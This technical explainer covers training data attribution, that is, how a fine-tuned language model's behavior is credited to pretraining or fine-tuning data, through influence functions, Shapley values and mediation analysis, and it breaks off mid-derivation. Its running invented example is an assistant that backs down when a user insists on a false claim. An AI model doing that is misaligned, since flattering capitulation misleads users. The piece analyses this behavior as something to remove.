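# Attributing a Fine-Tuned Model's Behavior to Pretraining or Fine-Tuning Data

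## How is a language model trained in stages, and what is training data attribution?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible continuation of the words so far. Developers train it in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the network processes trillions of words of web pages, papers and code. Pretraining, followed by some further training on selected text, produces a base model, which can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. The later stages, together called fine-tuning, use example conversations, comparisons between responses, and rewards to turn the base model into a system that answers questions.

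When the finished assistant flatters a user or solves an equation, the behavior may depend on the pretraining text, the fine-tuning data, or both together. Training data attribution is the study of that dependence. It matters in practice because a developer who wants to remove a behavior can change the fine-tuning data and retrain in days, whereas a new pretraining run takes weeks on a thousand processors.

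### Loss, gradient and checkpoint

A model of this kind consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a training text $x$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L(x,\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

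A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry measures how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves all parameters a short step against the gradient, then repeats this on the next batch of text. The learning rate sets the length of the step, and developers usually raise it during a brief warm-up and lower it towards the end. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point during training.

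### One pipeline from end to end

Most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints from every stage of training its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out its reasoning before it answers, is trained in the following stages.

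| Stage | Data | Amount | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages (76%), science PDFs (14%), code (7%), mathematics, encyclopedias | Up to 5.93 trillion tokens | Predicting the next token |
| Midtraining | Selected web text and PDFs, synthetic mathematics, code, question-answer pairs, reasoning traces, instructions | 100 billion tokens | Predicting the next token |
| Long-context extension | Long documents (34%) mixed with midtraining data (66%) | 50 billion tokens (7B model) or 100 billion (32B) | Predicting the next token |
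| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts with worked-out responses | About 2.27 million examples | Imitating the response |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | Prompts with a better and a worse response | 200,000 prompts | Favoring the better response |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Prompts with an automatic grader | About 105,000 prompts | Earning a high grade |

Pretraining used over 90% of the compute for the base model. Midtraining used under 2% of the text, yet the 7B model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during that stage. A stage's token count is therefore a poor guide to how much of the model's behavior to attribute to it.

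In SFT, the model learns to reproduce given responses. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the responses used in Olmo 3 Think's SFT. Both are open models trained to reason at length. The prompts are weighted heavily towards mathematics and programming, with smaller shares for conversation, following precise instructions and safety. The model trains on the whole set twice.

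Preference tuning uses direct preference optimization (DPO), an algorithm that raises the probability of the better response in a pair relative to the worse one. Ettinger and colleagues took the better responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the worse ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. When they compared training methods on a development version of the 7B model, further SFT on the better responses alone lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. A text's effect on a model thus depends on the training objective as well as on its words.

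In reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of responses to a prompt instead of copying a supplied one. A grader scores the responses, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. For example, if three of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the group's average is 0.375. Each correct answer then receives a weight of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. If all responses in a group earn the same score, the group has no effect on the parameters. For mathematics, the grader compares the result with a reference answer; for code, it runs tests; and for open conversation, another language model assigns the score. Much of the text that shapes the model in this stage is its own output, which no one could have listed in advance.

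### What a stage inherits and what it replaces

Each stage starts with the parameters from the previous stage. The data and learning-rate schedule change between stages. The objective stays the same until the end of the base model's training. SFT still trains the model to predict tokens, but developers commonly compute the loss only on the response. DPO and RL use their own objectives.

The step sizes become much smaller as training proceeds. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a full set of learning rates for a 1.9-billion-parameter model from Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. The rate was $5\times10^{-4}$ for most of pretraining and fell to $5\times10^{-6}$ in the final phase. SFT used $10^{-5}$ and DPO used $10^{-6}$, a fiftieth and a five-hundredth of the pretraining peak.

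Actual training departs from this scheme in several ways. The best SFT run in the Index report also inherited the optimizer state, the running averages of past gradients that the training algorithm keeps, and it mixed pretraining text back in at 40% of tokens. That run scored 1.93 out of 3 on an internal test, against 1.79 for SFT with neither measure. Olmo 3's developers sometimes average checkpoints, so the next stage inherits parameters that no single run produced. Their SFT model, for example, is a weighted merge of two runs with different learning rates. An earlier stage can also affect what data a later one contains. For the 7B Think model, Ettinger and colleagues had the DPO checkpoint attempt each RL prompt eight times and discarded prompts that it solved more than 62.5% of the time. Different pretraining text would have changed which prompts the checkpoint solved, and therefore which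 prompts stayed in the RL dataset.

### Attribution as a question about retraining

Attributing a behavior to a piece of training data means claiming that the model would have behaved differently, by some amount, if it had been trained without that data or with more weight on it. This is different from finding a source that supports what the model wrote, because a web page can confirm an answer without having contributed to it.

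*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) separates several such claims that are easy to confuse. Let $f$ be a measurement of the behavior, such as the probability of a particular response. Removing an example $z$ changes the measurement by $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$, where $\theta$ and $\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters after training with and without $z$. The effect of reweighting $z$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to the weight of $z$, evaluated at weight 1. Replacing data mixture $w$ with $w'$ changes the measurement by $f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$. An estimate of one of these quantities does not establish another. For example, slightly reweighting one document can have little effect because the training data contains a thousand similar documents, even though removing all of them can have a large effect.

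The direct way to measure any of them is to retrain the model, but this is impractical for a single document. Training the 32B Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, costing roughly $2.75 million at market prices, and the pretraining mix holds 3.87 billion documents. Results also vary by chance. Two midtraining runs of the 32B model with different random seeds scored 66.8 and 65.4 on the mathematics benchmarks, a difference surely larger than the effect of any one document. Retraining remains the standard of proof, but it is practical only for large groups of data, small models, or the short late stages of training.

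### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of reweighting an example without any retraining. Suppose that training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss over $n$ examples. Add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ on one example $z$. The lowest point shifts, and calculus gives the rate of the shift:

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

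The influence of $z$ on the behavior $f$ follows by the chain rule:

$$I_f(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor, the gradient of the loss on the example, determines the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. The middle factor, $H^{-1}$, converts that pull into a change in the parameters, given all the other training data. The first factor converts the parameter change into a change in the behavior. A positive $I_f(z)$ means that more weight on $z$ would strengthen the behavior. Removing the example corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted effect is $-I_f(z)/n$.

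$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it describes the loss's curvature. If the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum along some direction, the rest of the data keeps the parameters near that minimum, and one more example hardly moves them. If the loss rises slowly, the same example moves them much farther. With curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another, equal gradient components move the parameters 100 times farther in the second direction, a difference that comparing raw gradients doesn't capture.

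The Hessian is too large to compute directly. It has one row and one column for every parameter, so for a 7-billion-parameter model it would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, too many to store or invert. Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) makes the problem manageable by ignoring interactions between layers and building each layer's curvature matrix from two smaller ones, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, two matrices of about 17 million entries each replace one of about 280 trillion. Inverting the small matrices is enough to invert the large one. The eigenvalue correction then uses data to re-estimate how steep the loss is along each direction the small matrices define.

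Anthropic's *Studying large language model generalization with influence functions* (2023) applied this method to models of up to 52 billion parameters. It reports accuracy similar to that of older estimators, with a curvature step that ran orders of magnitude faster. Computing a gradient for every candidate training text still takes a lot of computation, so the study narrowed the candidates by keyword overlap and processed many queries together. It also found that influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases of a text appeared in the opposite order, which is a reason not to assume that influence tracks subject matter.

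The estimate has limits even within one stage. The derivation assumes that training ended at the lowest point of a single loss. Large models stop short of that point, and fine-tuning then moves the parameters towards the minimum of another loss, so the basic formula no longer holds for pretraining data. Removing data with high scores is also not guaranteed to help. Matlin and colleagues recount an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to rank pretraining documents by their influence on toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Dropping the top tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but noticeably weakened the model's general language ability. Scoring individual tokens worked far better because whole documents were too coarse a unit. Penalizing the clusters of tokens with the highest scores during training cut toxicity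 by a factor of four to ten.

Several other methods compete with influence functions or check their results:

- Retraining on subsets: train many models on different selections of the data and fit a simple model that predicts the behavior from the selection.
- Gradient similarity: score an example by how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient of the behavior, at one checkpoint or summed over several, without the curvature term.
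- Activation probes: find a direction in the network's internal activity that goes with the behavior, and look for training examples that produce strong activity along it.
- An LLM judge: have a language model read the training examples and rate how likely each one is to encourage the behavior.

Probes and judges can identify possible sources of a behavior with little compute. Neither estimates the outcome of a different training run, so a retraining experiment is needed to check their results.

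### A partly conventional boundary

Attributing a behavior to pretraining or fine-tuning requires a boundary between the two, and developers choose that boundary partly by habit. The Allen Institute's previous report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), describes its midtraining mix as specialized data for the annealing phase of pretraining, when the learning rate falls. For Olmo 3, the same kind of training is a separate stage.

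The contents of the stages overlap as well. Instruction data make up 6.1% of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens, and about a sixth of that comes from the SFT set of Tülu 3, the institute's earlier fine-tuning recipe. Reasoning traces add another 8.3%. Prompts from Tülu 3 appear again in SFT, DPO and RL. The formatting is mainly what changes. In midtraining, blank lines separate the messages of a conversation. When Ettinger and colleagues tried the special markers that chat models use, the base model began to emit them in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 49 to 0, largely because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. Chat data also had some influence on the web text used in pretraining. The developers selected high-quality pages with a classifier trained partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good text, and they repeated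 the best-rated pages up to seven times.

Overlap between midtraining and SFT data can make ablation results misleading. If a researcher deletes a group of conversations from the SFT set and the behavior persists, the behavior may come from ordinary web text or from related conversations that the model saw in midtraining.

Two experiments measured the effect of this material. Ettinger and colleagues removed the instructions and reasoning traces from an intermediate version of the midtraining mix while holding the total number of tokens fixed. The base model's average benchmark score was 48.8 without them and 50.7 with them, and its mathematics score was 43.1 without them and 48.7 with them. Li and colleagues tested instruction data alone. From one checkpoint, they ran two versions of the last phase of pretraining, each 50,000 steps long. One used natural text with a high share of curated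 sources, and the other used the same mix plus 7% instruction data. Adding the instruction data raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, from 43.75 to 51.21, and the score on GSM8K from 12.81 to 28.89.

The model probably did not gain seven points' worth of new knowledge from so small an addition. Li and colleagues write of inflated benchmark scores, and familiarity with the format of exam questions could account for part of the gain, but their experiment does not separate this from new knowledge. The effect also varied. The score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the plausible continuation of a passage, fell from 63.21 to 57.80 in the ablation, yet in the pair of models that Bilibili released, the one with instruction data scored 18 points higher on it. The MMLU result still complicates attribution to a training stage. Both branches are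 base models, so anyone comparing models from the base stage onward would attribute the seven points to pretraining, although the data responsible are of a kind that many developers reserve for SFT.

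## How should credit be divided when pretraining and fine-tuning both matter?

Even when a developer has defined where pretraining ends and fine-tuning begins, a behavior may depend on data from both stages. Saying that one stage caused the behavior can then mean that the behavior disappears without that stage's relevant data (necessity), that adding the data produces the behavior (sufficiency), or that the data accounts for some average share of the behavior. These meanings require different formulas, which can give very different numbers for the same model.

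### Four training runs

In an invented example, an assistant sometimes gives in when a user insists on a false claim. Its pretraining corpus contains forum threads in which people back down under pressure, and its fine-tuning data contains conversations in which an assistant does so. The developer trains the model four times, always through both stages, changing only whether the threads and the conversations are included. The table shows how often each model backs down.

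| | Without the fine-tuning examples | With the fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|
| Without the pretraining documents | 2% | 10% |
| With the pretraining documents | 6% | 50% |

Write $v(S)$ for the rate when the training data includes the sources in $S$, with $P$ for the pretraining documents and $F$ for the fine-tuning examples. Necessity compares the full run with a run that lacks one source:

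$$N_P = v(PF) - v(F) = 50 - 10 = 40 \qquad N_F = v(PF) - v(P) = 50 - 6 = 44$$

Sufficiency compares a run that has only one source with a run that has neither:

$$S_P = v(P) - v(\varnothing) = 6 - 2 = 4 \qquad S_F = v(F) - v(\varnothing) = 10 - 2 = 8$$

The two necessity effects add up to 84 points, but the data raised the rate by only 48. The two sufficiency effects add up to 12, which is far too little. The gap in both cases is the interaction, the part of the increase that appears only when both sources are present:

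$$I = v(PF) - v(P) - v(F) + v(\varnothing) = 50 - 6 - 10 + 2 = 36$$

Both necessity effects include the 36 points that come from the combination, and neither sufficiency effect includes any of them. The most informative way to divide the 48 points is therefore 4 for the documents alone, 8 for the examples alone and 36 for the combination.

Epidemiologists have long faced the same double counting. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* examines global estimates of the share of esophageal cancer deaths that would not occur without each of five risk factors, including smoking (39.1%) and alcohol (31.8%). The five shares add up to 115.8%. The paper's recalculation attributes 41.9% of deaths to the factors' separate effects, about a third to their interactions, and 25.4% to other causes.

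### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

The differences above describe the model's average rate. For a single response, the question is whether this particular capitulation would have happened without the data. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity (PN) as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the rates with and without the cause, then under two assumptions

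$$\mathrm{PN} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} \qquad \mathrm{PS} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

With the pretraining documents, the fine-tuning examples have a PN of 44/50 (88%) and a PS of 44/94 (47%). Without the documents, the same examples have a PS of 8/98 (about 8%). The sufficiency of the examples therefore depends on the base model.

One assumption is that nothing else influences both the cause and the outcome. A retraining experiment satisfies this because the developer chooses which data to include. The other assumption is monotonicity, which here means the data never prevents the behavior on a prompt where it would otherwise have occurred. That is doubtful for fine-tuning, since a conversation in which the assistant concedes one kind of point may also teach it to hold firm on another. If monotonicity fails, Tian and Pearl's formula for PN gives only a lower bound, so the true value in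 the example could be anywhere from 88% to 100%.

### The average share

A developer who wants two numbers that add up to 48 could assign credit in the order of training. Pretraining then gets the 4 points it produces alone, and fine-tuning gets the 44 points it adds afterwards. Comparing checkpoints before and after a stage also credits the later stage with the whole interaction. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), for example, tracked how much different parts of a prompt contributed to the answers of successive Olmo 3 7B Think checkpoints, on instruction-following problems that an early SFT checkpoint had failed. SFT changed the pattern of contributions most, and reinforcement learning changed it less. This comparison shows when the pattern changed, but not how reinforcement learning would have worked without the preceding SFT, or how SFT would have worked from a different base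 model.

Reversing the order of the accounts gives fine-tuning 8 points and pretraining 40. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, averages over all orders. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. For $n$ sources, where $D$ is the full set, the share of source $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

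With two sources, this is the average of the sufficiency effect and the necessity effect:

$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(4 + 40) = 22 \qquad \phi_F = \tfrac{1}{2}(8 + 44) = 26$$

The shares add up to 48 because each source receives half of the interaction. Ghorbani and Zou justify the rule by three conditions: a source that never changes the result gets nothing, two sources with identical effects get equal shares, and when two scores are added together, each source's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two scores. Only the Shapley formula satisfies all three, up to a constant factor. The conditions are about fairness, which suits Ghorbani and Zou's original problem of compensating people for their data. They don't establish that 18 of the 36 joint points physically came from pretraining. Deleting the pretraining documents will lower the rate by 40 points, which is more than their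 22-point share.

The number of training runs also rises quickly with the number of sources. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) points out that computing Shapley values exactly often takes exponential time. Two sources require four training runs, but six sources, such as the relevant data in each of Olmo 3 Think's six stages, would require 64. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the number by adding sources in randomly sampled orders and stopping each order once another source adds almost nothing.

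### Skipping a whole stage

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, give a formal definition of credit for a stage as a whole. A stage $S$ is a set of parameter updates, and its effect on a behavior measure $\gamma$ for a test input $x$ is

$$\tau_S = \gamma(x,\theta_K) - \gamma(x,\theta_K(0_S))$$

Here $\theta_K$ are the final parameters and $\theta_K(0_S)$ are the parameters training would have reached if it had skipped only the updates in $S$. This is a necessity measure, but it removes the whole stage, not only the data relevant to a behavior. Without pretraining, the fine-tuning in the example would start from random parameters and the resulting model could hardly produce a sentence, so pretraining would be necessary for every behavior that requires language. Removing only the forum threads gives a more useful answer, although someone must first decide which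 documents count as relevant.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate $\tau_S$ without retraining. For each update in the stage, they record how much it changed the parameters and the optimizer's momentum. They carry this change forward through every later update, using that update's learning rate, momentum, weight decay and local curvature. They then multiply the resulting parameter change by the gradient of the behavior. The estimate for the stage is the sum of these products over its updates.

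Because the estimate for any set of updates is the sum of the individual estimates, the estimates for two stages always add up to the estimate for both together. The true effects in the invented example are 40, 44 and 48, which no additive estimate can reproduce. Zhang and colleagues' error bound also grows with the square of the size of a stage's updates and exponentially with the number of steps that follow, so pretraining is the hardest stage to estimate.

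On small problems, the method's estimates agreed fairly well with the results of retraining. Across three training stages, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.86 to 0.98 for a toxic-comment classifier fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 3, and 0.55 to 0.84 for a network that classifies photographs of faces. The toxic-comment classifier's stages were all part of its fine-tuning, so the experiment didn't test how well the method divides credit between a language model's pretraining and its fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues leave the method's application to large models as an open question.

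### When several sources would each be enough

While interaction makes the sum of necessity effects too large, redundancy makes it too small. In a variant of the invented example, the fine-tuning data contains three groups of relevant conversations, and any one of them is enough to raise the rate to 50% when the pretraining documents are present. Each group has a necessity effect of 0, because the other two remain when it is removed, but removing all three lowers the rate by 44 points. Matlin and colleagues make the general point that summed document scores do not equal a group effect.

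Epidemiologists call a set of conditions that together produce a disease a sufficient cause, and one disease can have several. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of tuberculosis: the bacterium is part of every sufficient cause but never produces the disease by itself, while factors such as overcrowding are part of only some. The pretraining documents in the modified example resemble the bacterium because every combination that reaches 50% includes them, while each group of conversations can be replaced.

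Redundancy also means that removing the data that produced a behavior may not prevent the behavior. *Sufficient component cause simulations* describes a framework in which the first set of causes to become complete is responsible for the disease, even if the person later completes other sets. Similarly, the first group of conversations in the training order may have established the assistant's habit, and the other two may have added nothing. Deleting that first group would still not remove the habit, because the next group would establish it instead.

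The Shapley value gives interchangeable groups equal credit, but it then depends on how finely someone divides the data. Treat the three groups as separate sources and assume that any of them alone gives 10% without the documents. The documents come first in a quarter of the possible orders, where they add 4 points, and later in the other three quarters, where they add 40. Their share is

$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{4}\times 4 + \tfrac{3}{4}\times 40 = 31$$

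The three groups share the remaining 17 points. When the fine-tuning data was counted as one source, fine-tuning had the larger share, 26 points to 22. Counting the same data as three sources gives pretraining the larger share, even though the training runs are the same.

A behavior is called elicited if it was already available in the base model and many different kinds of fine-tuning data can bring it out, and taught if it depends on particular fine-tuning examples. Finding that parts of the fine-tuning data are interchangeable is evidence of elicitation only if those parts differ in content. If a dataset contains a thousand near-copies of one example, removing any hundred of them can leave the behavior unchanged even though the behavior may have been taught.

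The best-known claim about what each stage contributes is that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, while fine-tuning mainly sets the style and format. LIMA's developers proposed this after fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 curated examples. The model came near GPT-4 in a human evaluation, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). The result shows that 1,000 examples were sufficient given that base model, but dividing the credit is hard without further experiments. Fine-tuning on other sets would test whether those examples were replaceable, and varying the pretraining data would test what it contributed.

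### Two routes from pretraining data

So far we have assumed that the fine-tuning data does not depend on the pretraining corpus. In practice, a pretrained model may write or select some of the fine-tuning text, so pretraining data can affect the finished model through that text as well as through the parameters from which fine-tuning starts.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) models mathematically how pretraining affects later stages through the starting parameters, using a simplified learner that goes through pretraining, SFT with partly wrong labels, and reinforcement learning with rare rewards. Limited pretraining data puts a lower limit on the error that later training can reach. This limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. Better pretraining also makes the learner less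 sensitive to the wrong labels, so the stages interact. Because the pretraining part of the model is linear, the general pattern is more likely to hold for language models than the specific numbers.

Models are now commonly trained on text generated by other models. Olmo 3 Think's SFT responses, for example, came mostly from other models. When a teacher model writes a student's training data, documents from the teacher's corpus can affect the student even if the student's own corpus never included them.

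This route can change the answer in the invented example. Suppose a model pretrained on the same corpus wrote the fine-tuning conversations, and that without the forum threads it would have written none in which the assistant backs down. Removing the threads would then remove those conversations too. The rate would fall from 50% to 2%, so the effect of the pretraining documents would be all 48 points instead of 40.

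Causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, offers a way to separate the routes. Let $Y(p, M(q))$ be the rate when the model's own pretraining includes the documents ($p=1$) or lacks them ($p=0$), and a model pretrained with ($q=1$) or without them ($q=0$) generates the fine-tuning data $M$. The total effect can be split in two ways:

$$48 = \underbrace{Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))}_{\text{parameters: } 6-2=4} + \underbrace{Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))}_{\text{generated data: } 50-6=44}$$

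$$48 = \underbrace{Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(1))}_{\text{parameters: } 50-10=40} + \underbrace{Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))}_{\text{generated data: } 10-2=8}$$

*Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) calls effects "pure" if they exclude the interaction and "total" if they include it. The pure effect through the parameters is 4 points, and the total effect is 40. The two versions agree only if there is no interaction. Measuring them requires the mixed cases $Y(1,M(0))$ and $Y(0,M(1))$, which a developer can obtain by swapping fine-tuning datasets between two pretrained models.

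### How the baseline and the measure change the verdict

Every formula above compares a model with an alternative model, which has to be trained on something in place of the missing data. If the developer replaces the fine-tuning examples with unrelated conversations, the rate might be 6%, as in the table. If the replacements show an assistant politely maintaining its position, the rate might be 1%. The necessity effect of the original examples would then rise from 44 to 49 points, but the additional 5 points would come from the replacements.

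The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Zhang and colleagues measure behavior by the logarithm of a probability, so equal ratios count as equal changes. In the invented example, the documents alone triple the rate from 2% to 6%, and the fine-tuning examples alone multiply it by five, to 10%. If the two effects multiplied, the combined rate would be 30%. The actual rate, 50%, is 1.67 times that. The interaction is therefore about 16% of the total effect on the logarithmic scale, compared with 75% in percentage points. If the combined rate had been exactly 30%, the interaction would have been zero on the logarithmic scale but still 16 percentage points on the ordinary scale.

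The division of credit can depend even more on which aspect of a behavior is measured. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports an experiment with a critic, a language model that predicts how much reward a response will earn. Its developers skipped the critic's SFT stage and trained it by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The prediction error ended at 0.056, compared with 0.051 when they included SFT, so SFT deserves little credit for the critic's accuracy. But it deserves much of the credit for the steady length of the critic's reasoning, which stayed in a narrow range with SFT but started higher and fluctuated widely throughout training without it.

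### The origin of a behavior and the place to fix it

A share of credit can summarize what produced a behavior without recommending any change. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes this use in medicine, where researchers say the major known risk factors account for about 25% of breast cancer in order to show how much remains unexplained.

A developer with a faulty assistant has to compare the cost and outcome of each fix instead. In the original four-run example, deleting the fine-tuning examples lowers the rate to 6% and requires only a new fine-tuning run, while deleting the pretraining documents lowers it to 10% and requires a new base model. Deleting the fine-tuning examples is therefore cheaper and more effective, and it would be even if the Shapley shares favored pretraining, as they did when the data was divided into three groups. In that redundant version,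 though, deleting one group achieves nothing, so the developer would have to find all three.

The best fix may also involve data that played no part in causing the behavior. Adding conversations in which the assistant holds its ground could lower the rate more than any deletion, although their earlier absence would not count as a contribution from either stage. Matlin and colleagues make a related distinction between past contribution and future usefulness, because data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it. They also cite experiments in which developers suppressed a behavior after training and it came back. A low rate immediately after a fine-tuning fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix will last through further training.

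## Why does attribution from the final model alone go wrong across stages?

Measuring each stage's contribution by experiment takes several training runs. Influence functions estimate it without those runs. The version that takes the least compute is single-checkpoint attribution, which computes every gradient at the final model's parameters, for both pretraining documents and fine-tuning examples. Outsiders often have no alternative, because many developers publish only the final model. The method gives rough estimates for fine-tuning examples, but its estimates for pretraining documents can even have the wrong sign.

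### What the influence function assumes

The influence formula rests on the fact that the gradient is zero at the lowest point of the average loss $\bar L$. With extra weight $\varepsilon$ on an example $z$, this condition becomes

$$\nabla \bar L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta) = 0$$

Differentiating this equation at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0$$

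and solving for the derivative gives the influence formula. The derivation therefore requires that training minimized a single objective, that the extra weight on $z$ changes that same objective, and that the minimum is unique, so the parameters have only one place to move to.

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets all of these conditions. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that influence estimates for such a model closely matched the results of leaving out one example and retraining. For neural networks the match was poor, even with a single training stage.

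A fine-tuned language model departs further from the assumptions because fine-tuning has moved its parameters away from the minimum of the pretraining loss. The gradient of that loss is no longer zero, so the equation above does not hold. Pooling the two datasets doesn't solve the problem. As Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the formula then requires the final parameters to be optimal for both datasets, but networks tend to get worse on earlier data as they train on later data.

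The curvature is also wrong. A document's effect on the base model depended on the curvature of the pretraining loss at the base model's parameters. The final checkpoint instead gives the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, which describes how tightly the fine-tuning data constrains the parameters. Fine-tuning conversations may barely constrain a direction that web text constrained tightly, and the formula will then exaggerate how far the document moved the parameters along that direction.

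The formula can't be computed for some fine-tuned models. A language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, but a developer may replace its output layer to make, say, a classifier with two outputs. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* that the classifier then has no valid gradient for the pretraining loss. A model fine-tuned into an assistant keeps its vocabulary, so the calculation returns a number even if the other assumptions don't hold.

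Finally, training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the Hessian may then have zero or negative curvature in some directions, which leaves the classical formula undefined. The usual fix replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature for the standard language-modeling loss. It then adds a small constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that flat directions don't produce infinite effects. This makes the formula computable but doesn't restore the link to pretraining.

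### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$. Its average pretraining loss is $\tfrac12(w-0)^2$, so pretraining ends at $w=0$. One pretraining document has the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and therefore pulls $w$ toward 1. Fine-tuning has the loss $\tfrac12(w-10)^2$ and runs for 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step replaces $w$ with

$$w - 0.1\,(w-10) = 0.9\,w + 1$$

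and after 20 steps $w = 10\,(1-0.9^{20}) = 8.78$.

The document's true influence can be followed through both stages. With extra weight $\varepsilon$ on the document, pretraining ends at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ instead of 0, so $w$ initially rises at a rate of $+1$ per unit of extra weight. If two fine-tuning runs start a small distance apart, each step leaves them 0.9 times as far apart as before. The influence on the final model is therefore

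$$0.9^{20} \times 1 = +0.12$$

Single-checkpoint attribution uses the document's gradient at the final parameter, $8.78 - 1 = 7.78$. The curvature is 1 in both stages, so it makes no difference here which one the formula uses:

$$-\,1^{-1}\times(8.78-1) = -7.78$$

The estimate has the wrong sign and is about 64 times too large.

The error comes from the second term in $-7.78 = 1 - 8.78$. The 1 is the document's influence on the base model, and 8.78 is the distance that fine-tuning moved $w$. The final model is far from where any pretraining document would put it, so every document appears to pull it back. The table gives the results for several documents and for one fine-tuning example that pulls toward 11.

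| Training text | True influence on final $w$ | Single-checkpoint estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining document at 0 | 0 | −8.78 |
| Pretraining document at 1 | +0.12 | −7.78 |
| Pretraining document at 3 | +0.36 | −5.78 |
| Fine-tuning example at 11 | +3.58 | +2.22 |

The document at 0 has no influence but gets the largest estimate in absolute terms. The estimate for the fine-tuning example has the right sign and is off by a factor of only 1.6, because this example did belong to the last objective. The error is worst when comparing stages. For equal extra weight in their own stage's average loss, the fine-tuning example has about 29 times the influence of the document at 1, but the single-checkpoint estimates make the document look 3.5 times as strong as the example, and in the opposite direction. Adding up such scores by stage would give a meaningless split of credit between pretraining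 and fine-tuning.

### The question that the formula does answer

In this example, −7.78 is the correct answer to a different question. Bae, Ng and colleagues showed that the damped Gauss-Newton formula describes how the parameters respond when someone modifies the following objective, in which $\theta_F$ are the final parameters:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta_F) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_F\rVert^2 + \varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

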